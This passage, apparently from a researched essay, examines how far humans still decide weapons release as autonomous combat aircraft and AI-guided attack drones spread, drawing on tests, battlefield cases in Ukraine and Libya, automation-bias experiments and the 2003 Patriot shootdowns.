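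Dogfighting is also an odd preparation for what the CCAs will do. In a dogfight the enemy has already been located and identified, and the software mostly has to point its aircraft's nose at the enemy first. A CCA carries the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that pilots usually fire at aircraft too far away to see. At that range the software has to work out from patchy sensor data how many aircraft there are, whose they are, and whether one of them has already fired. Simulators reproduce aerodynamics very well, so software can learn things that hold in real flight from billions of practice dogfights, but a simulation of how an enemy will jam, hide or bluff at long range is only as good as somebody's guess about that enemy.

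Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. By then DARPA had moved from the one-off X-62A to ordinary F-16s with an added kit that lets the pilot in the cockpit switch between flying by hand and letting the AI fly (DARPA, 2026). Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, the DARPA manager in charge, said that AI could help people manage long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how it would perform and how far people could trust it in war.

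### Orders from another cockpit

Other tests examined whether a pilot in one aircraft could command another by giving it tasks. In mid-2025 the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, experimental jet drones, in a simulated air battle, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo*.

NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a Navy test on 11 December 2025 in which Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, small jets the Navy normally uses as targets, off the coast of California. The rest of the fight was simulated over a computer network. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and ordered the two jets to defend particular patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the real jets moved to respond as ordered.

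A Navy official called this the first flight of "a fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. The jets chose their own manoeuvres, but a leader in a "virtual" aircraft told them what to defend. In this kind of exercise, a real person usually flies the virtual aircraft in a simulator. On the four-level scale in the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap, "human supervised" seems a better fit. Nobody reported that the jets had to decide whether to shoot.

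Ten months later, in October 2026, the Air Force ran a similar test with a real fighter. An F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks as it flew. The service had tested the aircraft's response to operator commands earlier that year, but this time the commands came from a pilot who was also flying a fighter. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the service did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. "High-level" orders could mean "go to this point and wait" or "keep enemy aircraft out of this area", and the second leaves far more decisions to the aircraft. How many such jets one pilot can keep track of is a separate question.

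### One shot, from radar track to missile

A CCA first fired a missile in July 2026, over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 at a target that existed only as data. In a short account quoted by TWZ, Anduril said its Lattice software took in a target track (a running estimate of where the target is and which way it is moving), an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

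With the Air Force's own description of the test, that is enough to sort most of the steps.

| Step | Machine or person | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A track of the target appears | Machine | Lattice took in the track |
| Someone concludes that it is hostile | Person | The test team had created the target, so there was no doubt |
| The order to engage | Person | An operator tasked the aircraft |
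| Flying to a firing position | Machine | The aircraft flew itself; how much it had to manoeuvre is not public |
| Preparing the missile and checking the conditions for launch | Machine | Software ran the sequence within limits that people had set |
| Release | Machine, on a person's decision | The missile left the aircraft |
| Steering the missile | Machine | There was no real aircraft to hit |

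In the same announcement, the Air Force stated its rule that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It said that only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, can decide to release a weapon. The announcement also quoted Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, praising the test for showing that these aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

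These statements are compatible because the operator decides that a particular target should be attacked, and the software carries out the steps that follow. A crewed fighter already works partly like this, since its computer prepares the missile and calculates whether the target is in range, but the pilot on board presses the button a moment before the missile leaves. With a CCA, the gap between the order and the launch can be much longer. If the jet is 60 kilometres from its firing position and flies at 300 metres a second, the gap is more than three minutes. In that time the target may turn for home, or somebody may discover that it is friendly.

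Much therefore depends on what counts as a parameter. An operator who orders an attack on a particular track has chosen the target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. She could also draw a line on the map and order the jet to attack any aircraft that crosses it in the next ten minutes. The line and the time limit are parameters she defined, but the software would choose the target. The Air Force's rule, read plainly, forbids this. Someone who wanted to relax the rule could argue that she decided on the release when she drew the line. Everything public about the July shot fits the stricter reading, because the operator ordered an attack on a specific target.

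The Air Force did not say in its announcement what the jet does if the radio link fails between the order to fire and the launch. If a human must keep command "at all times", the jet should hold fire, as a remotely piloted aircraft does when it loses its link, so a jammer could stop it from firing too.

The other prototype, the YFQ-42A, followed in November. It fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, which keeps the missile from reflecting radar before launch, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The target was also digital, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

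### Australia, Turkey and China

By then, uncrewed jets from two other countries had hit real aircraft. Both shots came in the last weeks of 2025, just inside the period Pentagon planners had picked for the start of unmanned air combat.

Australia's jet is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there to fly with crewed aircraft. In December 2025, one destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. It was working with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner that carries a large radar and a team of controllers. According to Boeing, an operator aboard the Wedgetail was in charge of the MQ-28 and authorised the shot. This is the clearest public account of who fired a large uncrewed combat aircraft's weapon.

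The Royal Australian Air Force described such a test rather differently in a short training note about a live firing, writing that a semi-autonomous aircraft could "detect, decide, and strike at range". The note does not identify the aircraft. If it was the MQ-28, the air force credited the machine with a decision that the Wedgetail's operator made. Official language can overstate or understate autonomy, so it is weak evidence of how autonomous an aircraft is.

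Turkey's Kizilelma, from the drone maker Baykar, had shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea about a week earlier. It found and tracked the target with its own Turkish-made radar and fired a Turkish-made Gökdoğan missile while crewed F-16s flew nearby. Baykar publicised the radar, the missile and the hit, but it is much less clear who approved the shot, and from where. It was most likely an operator on the ground, since Baykar's other drones have operators in ground stations.

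Even less is known about China's aircraft. At its military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several uncrewed combat jets, including the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing for attacking ground targets, and some new types that looked like fighters without cockpits. In November its air force released footage of a GJ-11 flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage shows that the GJ-11 can fly in formation, but not whether it was controlled by a remote pilot, a stored route or very capable mission software. By the end of 2025 China had not shown any of these jets shooting at another aircraft, so there was no such shot to examine for evidence of who released the weapon.

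### Targets that do not fight back

The Australian and Turkish shots tested whether the missile would reach a real aircraft, which the American ones could not. But a target drone flies where the test team sends it, and everyone on the range knows what it is. It does not jam the radar or fire back, and no airliner is flying behind it.

A digital target is easier still, because the track that enters the software can be perfectly clean, whereas a real radar loses aircraft, shows one as two and merges two into one. The American test teams had good reasons to start there. They could check whether the missile would separate safely from the aircraft, whether data would pass correctly between the two, and whether the jet would do what the operator told it, all without destroying anything. But the tests did not cover the hardest task in the table, deciding whether a target is hostile. In each of these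 firings people had decided that in advance, so the public record has no example of a CCA or its operator having to do it under pressure.

The tests have also been small in scale. Each American prototype has one announced live shot, and the F-22 pilot directed only one jet. In July 2026 an experimental Air Force unit at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The combat in that exercise was also simulated.

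UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s arrived at Tyndall Air Force Base at the start of December 2026 for Emerald Flag, an exercise in which they are to operate with crewed fighters as part of a bigger force. In September, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said that his people had never taken the jets through a large exercise "for real".

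## Whether jamming removes the human from small attack drones

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft that loses its radio link can hold fire and fly home, missing only one shot. Most small attack drones are quadcopters or light fixed-wing aircraft that carry an explosive charge and destroy themselves on impact. If the link breaks a few hundred metres from the target and the drone holds fire, the crew usually loses the drone as well as the shot.

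Forecasters who expected a person to approve every attack assumed that the link between operator and aircraft would work. U.S. Air Force planners recognized the risk in 2009, but they proposed keeping crewed aircraft for the most important targets, which does not solve the problem for quadcopters. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have jammed each other's drones along a front of about 1,100 kilometres. Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight. The dispute is about how much of the decision to attack a person still makes when a drone uses this software.

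### Why the link breaks near the target

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose an operator sends a drone at a tank 10 kilometres away, and a jammer as powerful as her transmitter stands beside the tank. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. One kilometre from the tank, the jamming is 81 times as strong as her signal, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times. Antennas, frequencies and hills change these numbers a good deal, but the link still tends to fail just when she has her best view of the target.

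A diving drone can also lose its link without jamming, when it drops behind trees or ridges that block the radio path. The Hornet, a fixed-wing loitering munition made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its Ukrainian operators through a Starlink satellite terminal, and steep dives sometimes make it lose the satellite. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, by the news agency UNIAN, summarises a Business Insider article in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the problem.

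Transmitting can also get the operator killed. In 2025 STM, the Turkish state-owned maker of a small attack quadcopter called the Kargu, announced a version that homes in on radio signals. In field tests it located a drone pilot.

### Following a target or finding one

The operator watching a road for a truck that carries an air-defence radar can use a feature Ukrainian crews call "target lock". She sees the truck on her screen, decides to attack it and marks it. The software then compares each new camera picture with the last, keeps the truck in the centre and steers towards it. If the link drops, the drone carries on towards the truck she chose.

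She has still decided to attack this truck, now, after looking at it and its surroundings, but she can no longer call off the attack if the minibus pulls up. Better software lengthens the time in which she can't intervene, because the drone can recognise targets from farther away. Recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If she hands over control at the recognition range and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can stop the attack for the last 12 seconds at 300 metres, 40 seconds at one kilometre and 80 seconds at two.

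In a design with the human out of the loop, the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road to attack any radar truck it finds, and never sees the truck it selects.

The second design can mistakenly attack a vehicle that no person has looked at. An operator using target lock can also choose the wrong vehicle, but she has looked at it, and the drone follows only that vehicle. A searching drone must classify every vehicle it sees. Suppose it mistakes one harmless vehicle in a hundred for a radar truck. If 50 harmless vehicles pass and no radar truck appears, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 40 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent.

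Software can fall between the two. If the marked truck passes under some trees and the software loses it, the program may search the picture for it again. When a similar truck comes out on the other side, the drone may attack a vehicle that nobody chose. Searching a small patch of the picture for two seconds only slightly extends the operator's decision. Searching the whole road for ten minutes goes beyond it, and engineers can get from one to the other by changing a couple of settings.

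Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that a human decision at the moment of attack is not essential. He says commanders can meet their legal duties earlier by restricting a searching weapon to areas where they expect no civilians and have taken precautions to keep them away. This works very well in the road example, because there are no harmless vehicles for the drone to mistake for a truck. It works less well when the targets are people, because soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are found in places with no civilians, and Nasu concedes that they are protected too.

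### Terminal guidance at the front

According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range quadcopters were the first drones to get AI guidance on a large scale, in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry says the software on its long-range drones works out the drone's position on the way by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite pictures. Near the target, the software switches from manual guidance to autonomous control (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026).

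American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already finding their position from pictures in the 1980s. Russia's weapons now do much the same as Ukraine's. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes Russian drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep going after the link fails.

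Neither army seems to publish the share of its drones that carry terminal guidance, so the available numbers give only a sense of scale. A defence source told Janes (2026), the defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits by drones of all types in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). That is about 205,000 every three months. Even if every Hornet had hit something, they would account for only about 5 percent of hits at the 2025 rate. Counting other guided drones would raise the guided share, perhaps by a lot.

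The ministry's total depends on video, and units earn points for each confirmed hit. A drone that has lost its link cannot send back video of its own hit, so a second drone has to film it. The total may therefore somewhat undercount guided hits, and units have a small incentive to keep the link working.

CSIS reported that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, because the attack no longer depends on a steady link or a skilled pilot. A guidance module costing about $50 from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, reportedly raises the success rate up to fourfold, and the Bumblebee quadcopter is said to score direct hits in more than 70 percent of attacks. Many of these figures probably came from people who make or use the equipment.

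The incentive to buy such modules would be strong even if the claims were exaggerated. If a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, each hit costs $2,500 in drones. A $50 module that triples or quadruples the success rate cuts that to about $690 to $920.

Published hit rates for guided drones often don't specify whether they are per launch or per target lock, and the two are not comparable. If a unit launches 100 drones, 50 might get close enough for an operator to mark a target, and 35 of those might hit. The maker can then truthfully report a hit rate of 70 percent per lock, while the unit's commander sees 35 percent per launch.

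Soldiers' own accounts are more modest but fairly convincing. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reported that a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that he would "absolutely" not have reached it without the extra guidance. However, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported, 18 months before 2027, that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. It also carried a warning from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who expected a "totally ruthless" form of drone war by 2027, with people partly or wholly removed from it.

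Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that all the systems then deployed on the battlefield still had a human in the control loop to a significant extent. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September did not expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term. He worried that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. But he still counted a drone as having an operator if a person guides it to an area and it then searches for and identifies the target by itself.

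Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. However, the defence ministry describes software taking over in that stage. Perhaps the prohibition covers only the choice of target, and software may still lock onto a target that a person has chosen.

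### Drones that chose for themselves

By the end of 2025, at least two operations had gone beyond target lock. In June, Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases in Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some of the drones lost their signal, and that software then flew them along a planned route and set off their warheads when it detected a target. People had chosen the bases knowing that rows of bombers were parked there, so few decisions were left to the software.

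Russia had been using a loitering munition called the V2U in combat since February 2025 and spent months testing whether the V2U could pick its own targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Nobody reported deaths from those trials.

The best-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no operator was flying it. The half-dozen drones in the group had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes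 that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read its stored terrain pictures and the code listing the kinds of object it was to attack.

Investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and let the software pick the exact aim point, such as a propane tank. "Machines are making decisions to strike," Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told The New York Times. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

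The deaths are weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than these descriptions suggest. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded above people sheltering below. A drone without target recognition could have done that. Meduza's evidence covers what the drones carried but includes no record of the flight, so the software may never have picked a tank before the crash. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, not in the one that killed the three people.

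Classifying the drone also requires knowing where it could search, because the list of object types is not enough. If a person chose this petrol station and the software could attack only tanks there, the drone looks close to a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, since an operator had selected the group of targets. If it would have gone on to attack any propane tank it recognised elsewhere in the city, it was a fully autonomous weapon.

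Mako warns that such weapons may leave little evidence, because there are no operator logs or video to examine. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia was quite informative, but only because the Russians had left the computers unencrypted, which they can easily fix.

Besides putting up about 240 miles of netting, the city's defenders are now trying to fool the drones' software by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. This may work, because such software is reliable only in conditions like those it trained on. In the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Jules Hurst describes a Google program that easily recognised vehicles on a road but made startling errors once the vehicles were turned over. Even if the sheeting works, a drone that no longer recognises the tank may hit nothing, or it may dive at something else.

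Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, said that Ukrainian forces had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. After his dismissal, he said the programme would continue (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

An older Ukrainian case rests mostly on one man's word. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in a single test about two years earlier. He said they flew several kilometres to a set area and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Kyiv has not confirmed it. SOFX places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a Ukrainian counteroffensive,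 which fits the summer of 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters killing soldiers autonomously in 2024, but its wording leaves it unclear whether Fedorov was the source. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and could benefit from the publicity, but it would be odd to invent the story when his own government denies having such weapons.

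### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Long before Zaporizhzhia, many people believed that the first autonomous attack had happened in Libya in 2020, when Turkey was helping the government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander in the east. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that retreating forces and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

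The passage is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya, a transfer for which the panel held Turkey responsible, but much weaker evidence of what they did there. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or ordinary armed drones carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapon could do, and a drone with target lock can also attack without a data connection once somebody has marked the target. Only the word "find" suggests a drone that searches for targets itself. The panel supported the sentence by citing a one-page infographic on the weapon. It did not describe a particular strike or say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

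Later accounts were more definite than the panel's report. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that according to the panel, government forces had used Kargu-2s to strike a retreating column. An account in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of a teaching casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes the panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, the casualties are Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems. The sentence goes on to mention their use "in a passive electro-optical role", which can hardly apply to soldiers. The same account notes that the panel never wrote outright that autonomous robots had killed people.

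Turkish officials denied the story. Ismail Demir, Turkey's defence procurement chief, said the armed forces had a clear procedure for the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. EurAsian Times, citing a Nikkei Asia interview, reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator pressed a button and could cancel the attack until the end. Both men had reasons to say so, since Turkey was accused of breaking an embargo.

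Five years later Güleryüz was advertising the opposite. At a Turkish military exercise in May 2026, one operator launched 20 Kargus with live warheads, and Güleryüz praised their "fully autonomous destruction of targets", according to STM (2026). The company's announcement also refers to "designated targets", so people had set up the targets in advance, on a range with no civilians and nobody trying to surrender. STM also called its radio-homing Kargu "fully autonomous" and then described a test dive "under operator control". The exercise is decent evidence that 20 small drones could share out targets among themselves in 2026, but almost no evidence about what happened in Libya in 2020.

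### The Harpy came first

The panel's list of weapons supplied to the Tripoli side also includes the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition, though this entry attracted far less attention than the Kargu-2. The panel identified a Harpy on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before it identified the Kargu-2. The Harpy is designed to attack without a link.

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the late 1980s, and China bought some in the 1990s. Britain's ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force fired at Iraqi radars in 1991, could do the same job for a shorter time. If its target switched off, the missile could climb, open a parachute and wait for a radar to switch on again. Machines could therefore select and attack targets by themselves more than thirty years before 2025. The Air Force planners of 2009 and most of the experts cited by Human Rights Watch, who expected this ability only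 after 2025, must have meant something more demanding.

They probably meant machines that recognise a wide range of targets by sight. That is a reasonable distinction, because few civilian objects emit the same pulses as a military radar, and a Harpy will not attack a tractor that emits none. But it cannot detect what stands next to the radar. It receives the same signal from a radar truck parked beside a block of flats as from one in a desert, so the minibus problem fully applies to it. People tolerated the Harpy for decades perhaps because radars usually stand on military sites, and because its targets are machines, although the machines have crews.

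The Harop, which Israel Aerospace Industries designed after the Harpy, restored the human's role. It has a camera and a data link through which an operator can pick the target and call off the attack. The Harop can therefore attack targets that do not transmit, such as a parked launcher, but unlike the Harpy, it has a link that an enemy can jam.

### Cables and better radios

Some people think engineers will fix the radio link and so remove the argument for autonomy. One way is to have the radio jump between many frequencies in a pattern the enemy does not know. If it uses 100 channels, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. In the example of the tank 10 kilometres away, the operator then keeps her advantage over the jammer until the drone is about 900 metres from the tank, instead of losing it at the halfway point. That is roughly the average distance at which CSIS found software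 recognising targets in combat.

A better radio and a target lock therefore work fairly well together. The operator can choose the tank herself at a kilometre, and the software only has to follow it. Jamming of this kind takes away her last chance to cancel but does not force her to let the drone search for its own target. The Hornet divides the work the same way at more than 200 kilometres, where a person chooses the target over a satellite link and software controls the dive. Russia has no satellite network of its own to match Starlink, which may be one reason it was testing drones with no antenna.

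The other way to overcome jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable, many kilometres long, that carries its pictures to the pilot and the pilot's commands back. The enemy cannot jam this link, and the pilot can break off the attack in the last second. StrategyPage's *Winning* puts fibre-optic drones at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's. These figures are hard to check, but if they are roughly right, a large part of both armies' drones can avoid jamming while a person stays in full control.

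The cable uses up weight that could go to explosives or batteries, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly from its crew. Fibre-optic drones reportedly fail to hit their targets as much as 80 percent of the time, according to Army Technology. Since nobody can jam them, the failures must have other causes, and some of the drones probably never find anything worth attacking. This is a reason to doubt that anti-jamming software will by itself raise hit rates to 70 percent per launch.

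Jamming alone is a weak argument for letting software choose the targets of drones that fly 20 kilometres or less. The argument is stronger for an army that lacks good satellite links and wants to strike a city 100 kilometres away, beyond the reach of a control cable.

Better control links do not help with the shortage of pilots, because a fibre-optic drone still needs one person watching one screen from launch to impact. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and, UNIAN reports, sees autonomy as a way to give each operator fewer decisions to make, and possibly to let one person control many drones at once.

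## Whether one person can really supervise weapons release

A soldier who controls many drones at once, as Ukraine hopes some soldiers will, can give each only a little attention. Forecasters who expected people to keep deciding on weapons release said little about how good those decisions had to be. Suppose software finds a target, recommends the shot and gives the operator ten seconds to answer. If she approves every shot, she is in the loop but prevents none of the software's mistakes.

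### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an operator misses a launcher that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice, as when an operator fires at a tractor that the software wrongly flagged.

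Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran what they call the first direct experiment on this bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. After the cadet answered, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst usually recommended an answer, and the cadet could switch to it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

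Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had already given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The 702 who matched the cadets in age and education served as a comparison group.

In the easier rounds, a careful look would settle the matter. When the AI gave advice in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from it 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent, but the advice was right in about half of the rounds. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model.

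Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. The model controls for task performance and knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the two surveys.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure may overstate their distrust because it probably includes everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. The analysis counts 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice.

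The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) as when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one "in training", so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the quality of the advice.

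Releasing a weapon is probably harder than this. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, while an operator who approves flagged targets sees the machine's answer first. Better software may not help her stay alert either. In a 2016 review that the West Point researchers cite, Lyell and Coiera concluded that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

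The advice can still be useful. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. On those figures, the tool removed about nine errors per hundred scans, and the bias accounted for fewer than two. A hospital should accept that trade-off, but an air-defence crew might hesitate, because errors at the same rate could mean shooting down airliners.

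### Two shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American soldiers made errors of commission with Patriot, the Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets preset limits unless somebody stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

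The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong before that minute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Programmers had based the software's description of an anti-radiation missile on types from around the world, which made it broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

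The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting was therefore the crew's best protection against the software's mistake, because they had almost nothing else to check its classification against.

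Eleven days after the Tornado, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that the matching reports had made everyone more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White. People in three places had agreed, but they were probably looking at similar radar tracks through the same kind of software, so their agreement was little more reliable than one person's judgement.

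The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's largely automatic operating method suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq, where there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements in the board's summary were against friendly aircraft, although two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would be a very good score in a recognition test.

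Kahn and colleagues add in their 2024 brief that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. Human approval made the shots traceable but did little to settle who was to blame. Central Command concluded that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules, and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It punished nobody over the F/A-18. The British inquiry found faults mostly in criteria, codes and training that other people had settled beforehand.

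Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from people relying on it too much, rather than from autonomy itself. The Patriot cases fit this argument fairly well, but the software's error came first, and narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado whatever the crew believed.

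The board's remedy was more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. This carries the risk of human error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. People can also misidentify aircraft without such a system. After three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot may have fired on them by mistake. All six crew members survived.

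### How many aircraft one person can run

The Patriot crews had one track to judge. A person in charge of several aircraft must also divide her time among them. Researchers who study how people work with robots use a simple estimate of how many she can manage, called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work by itself before it needs the operator again, and interaction time is how long she then spends on it. If each aircraft can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of aircraft she can control, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. While one aircraft works alone, she has time to deal with the other five.

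An operator supervising six aircraft is busy for every second of a twelve-minute cycle, so six is the most she could handle. This limit also assumes that the aircraft need her one at a time, which is reasonable for checking routes and fuel but not for weapons release.

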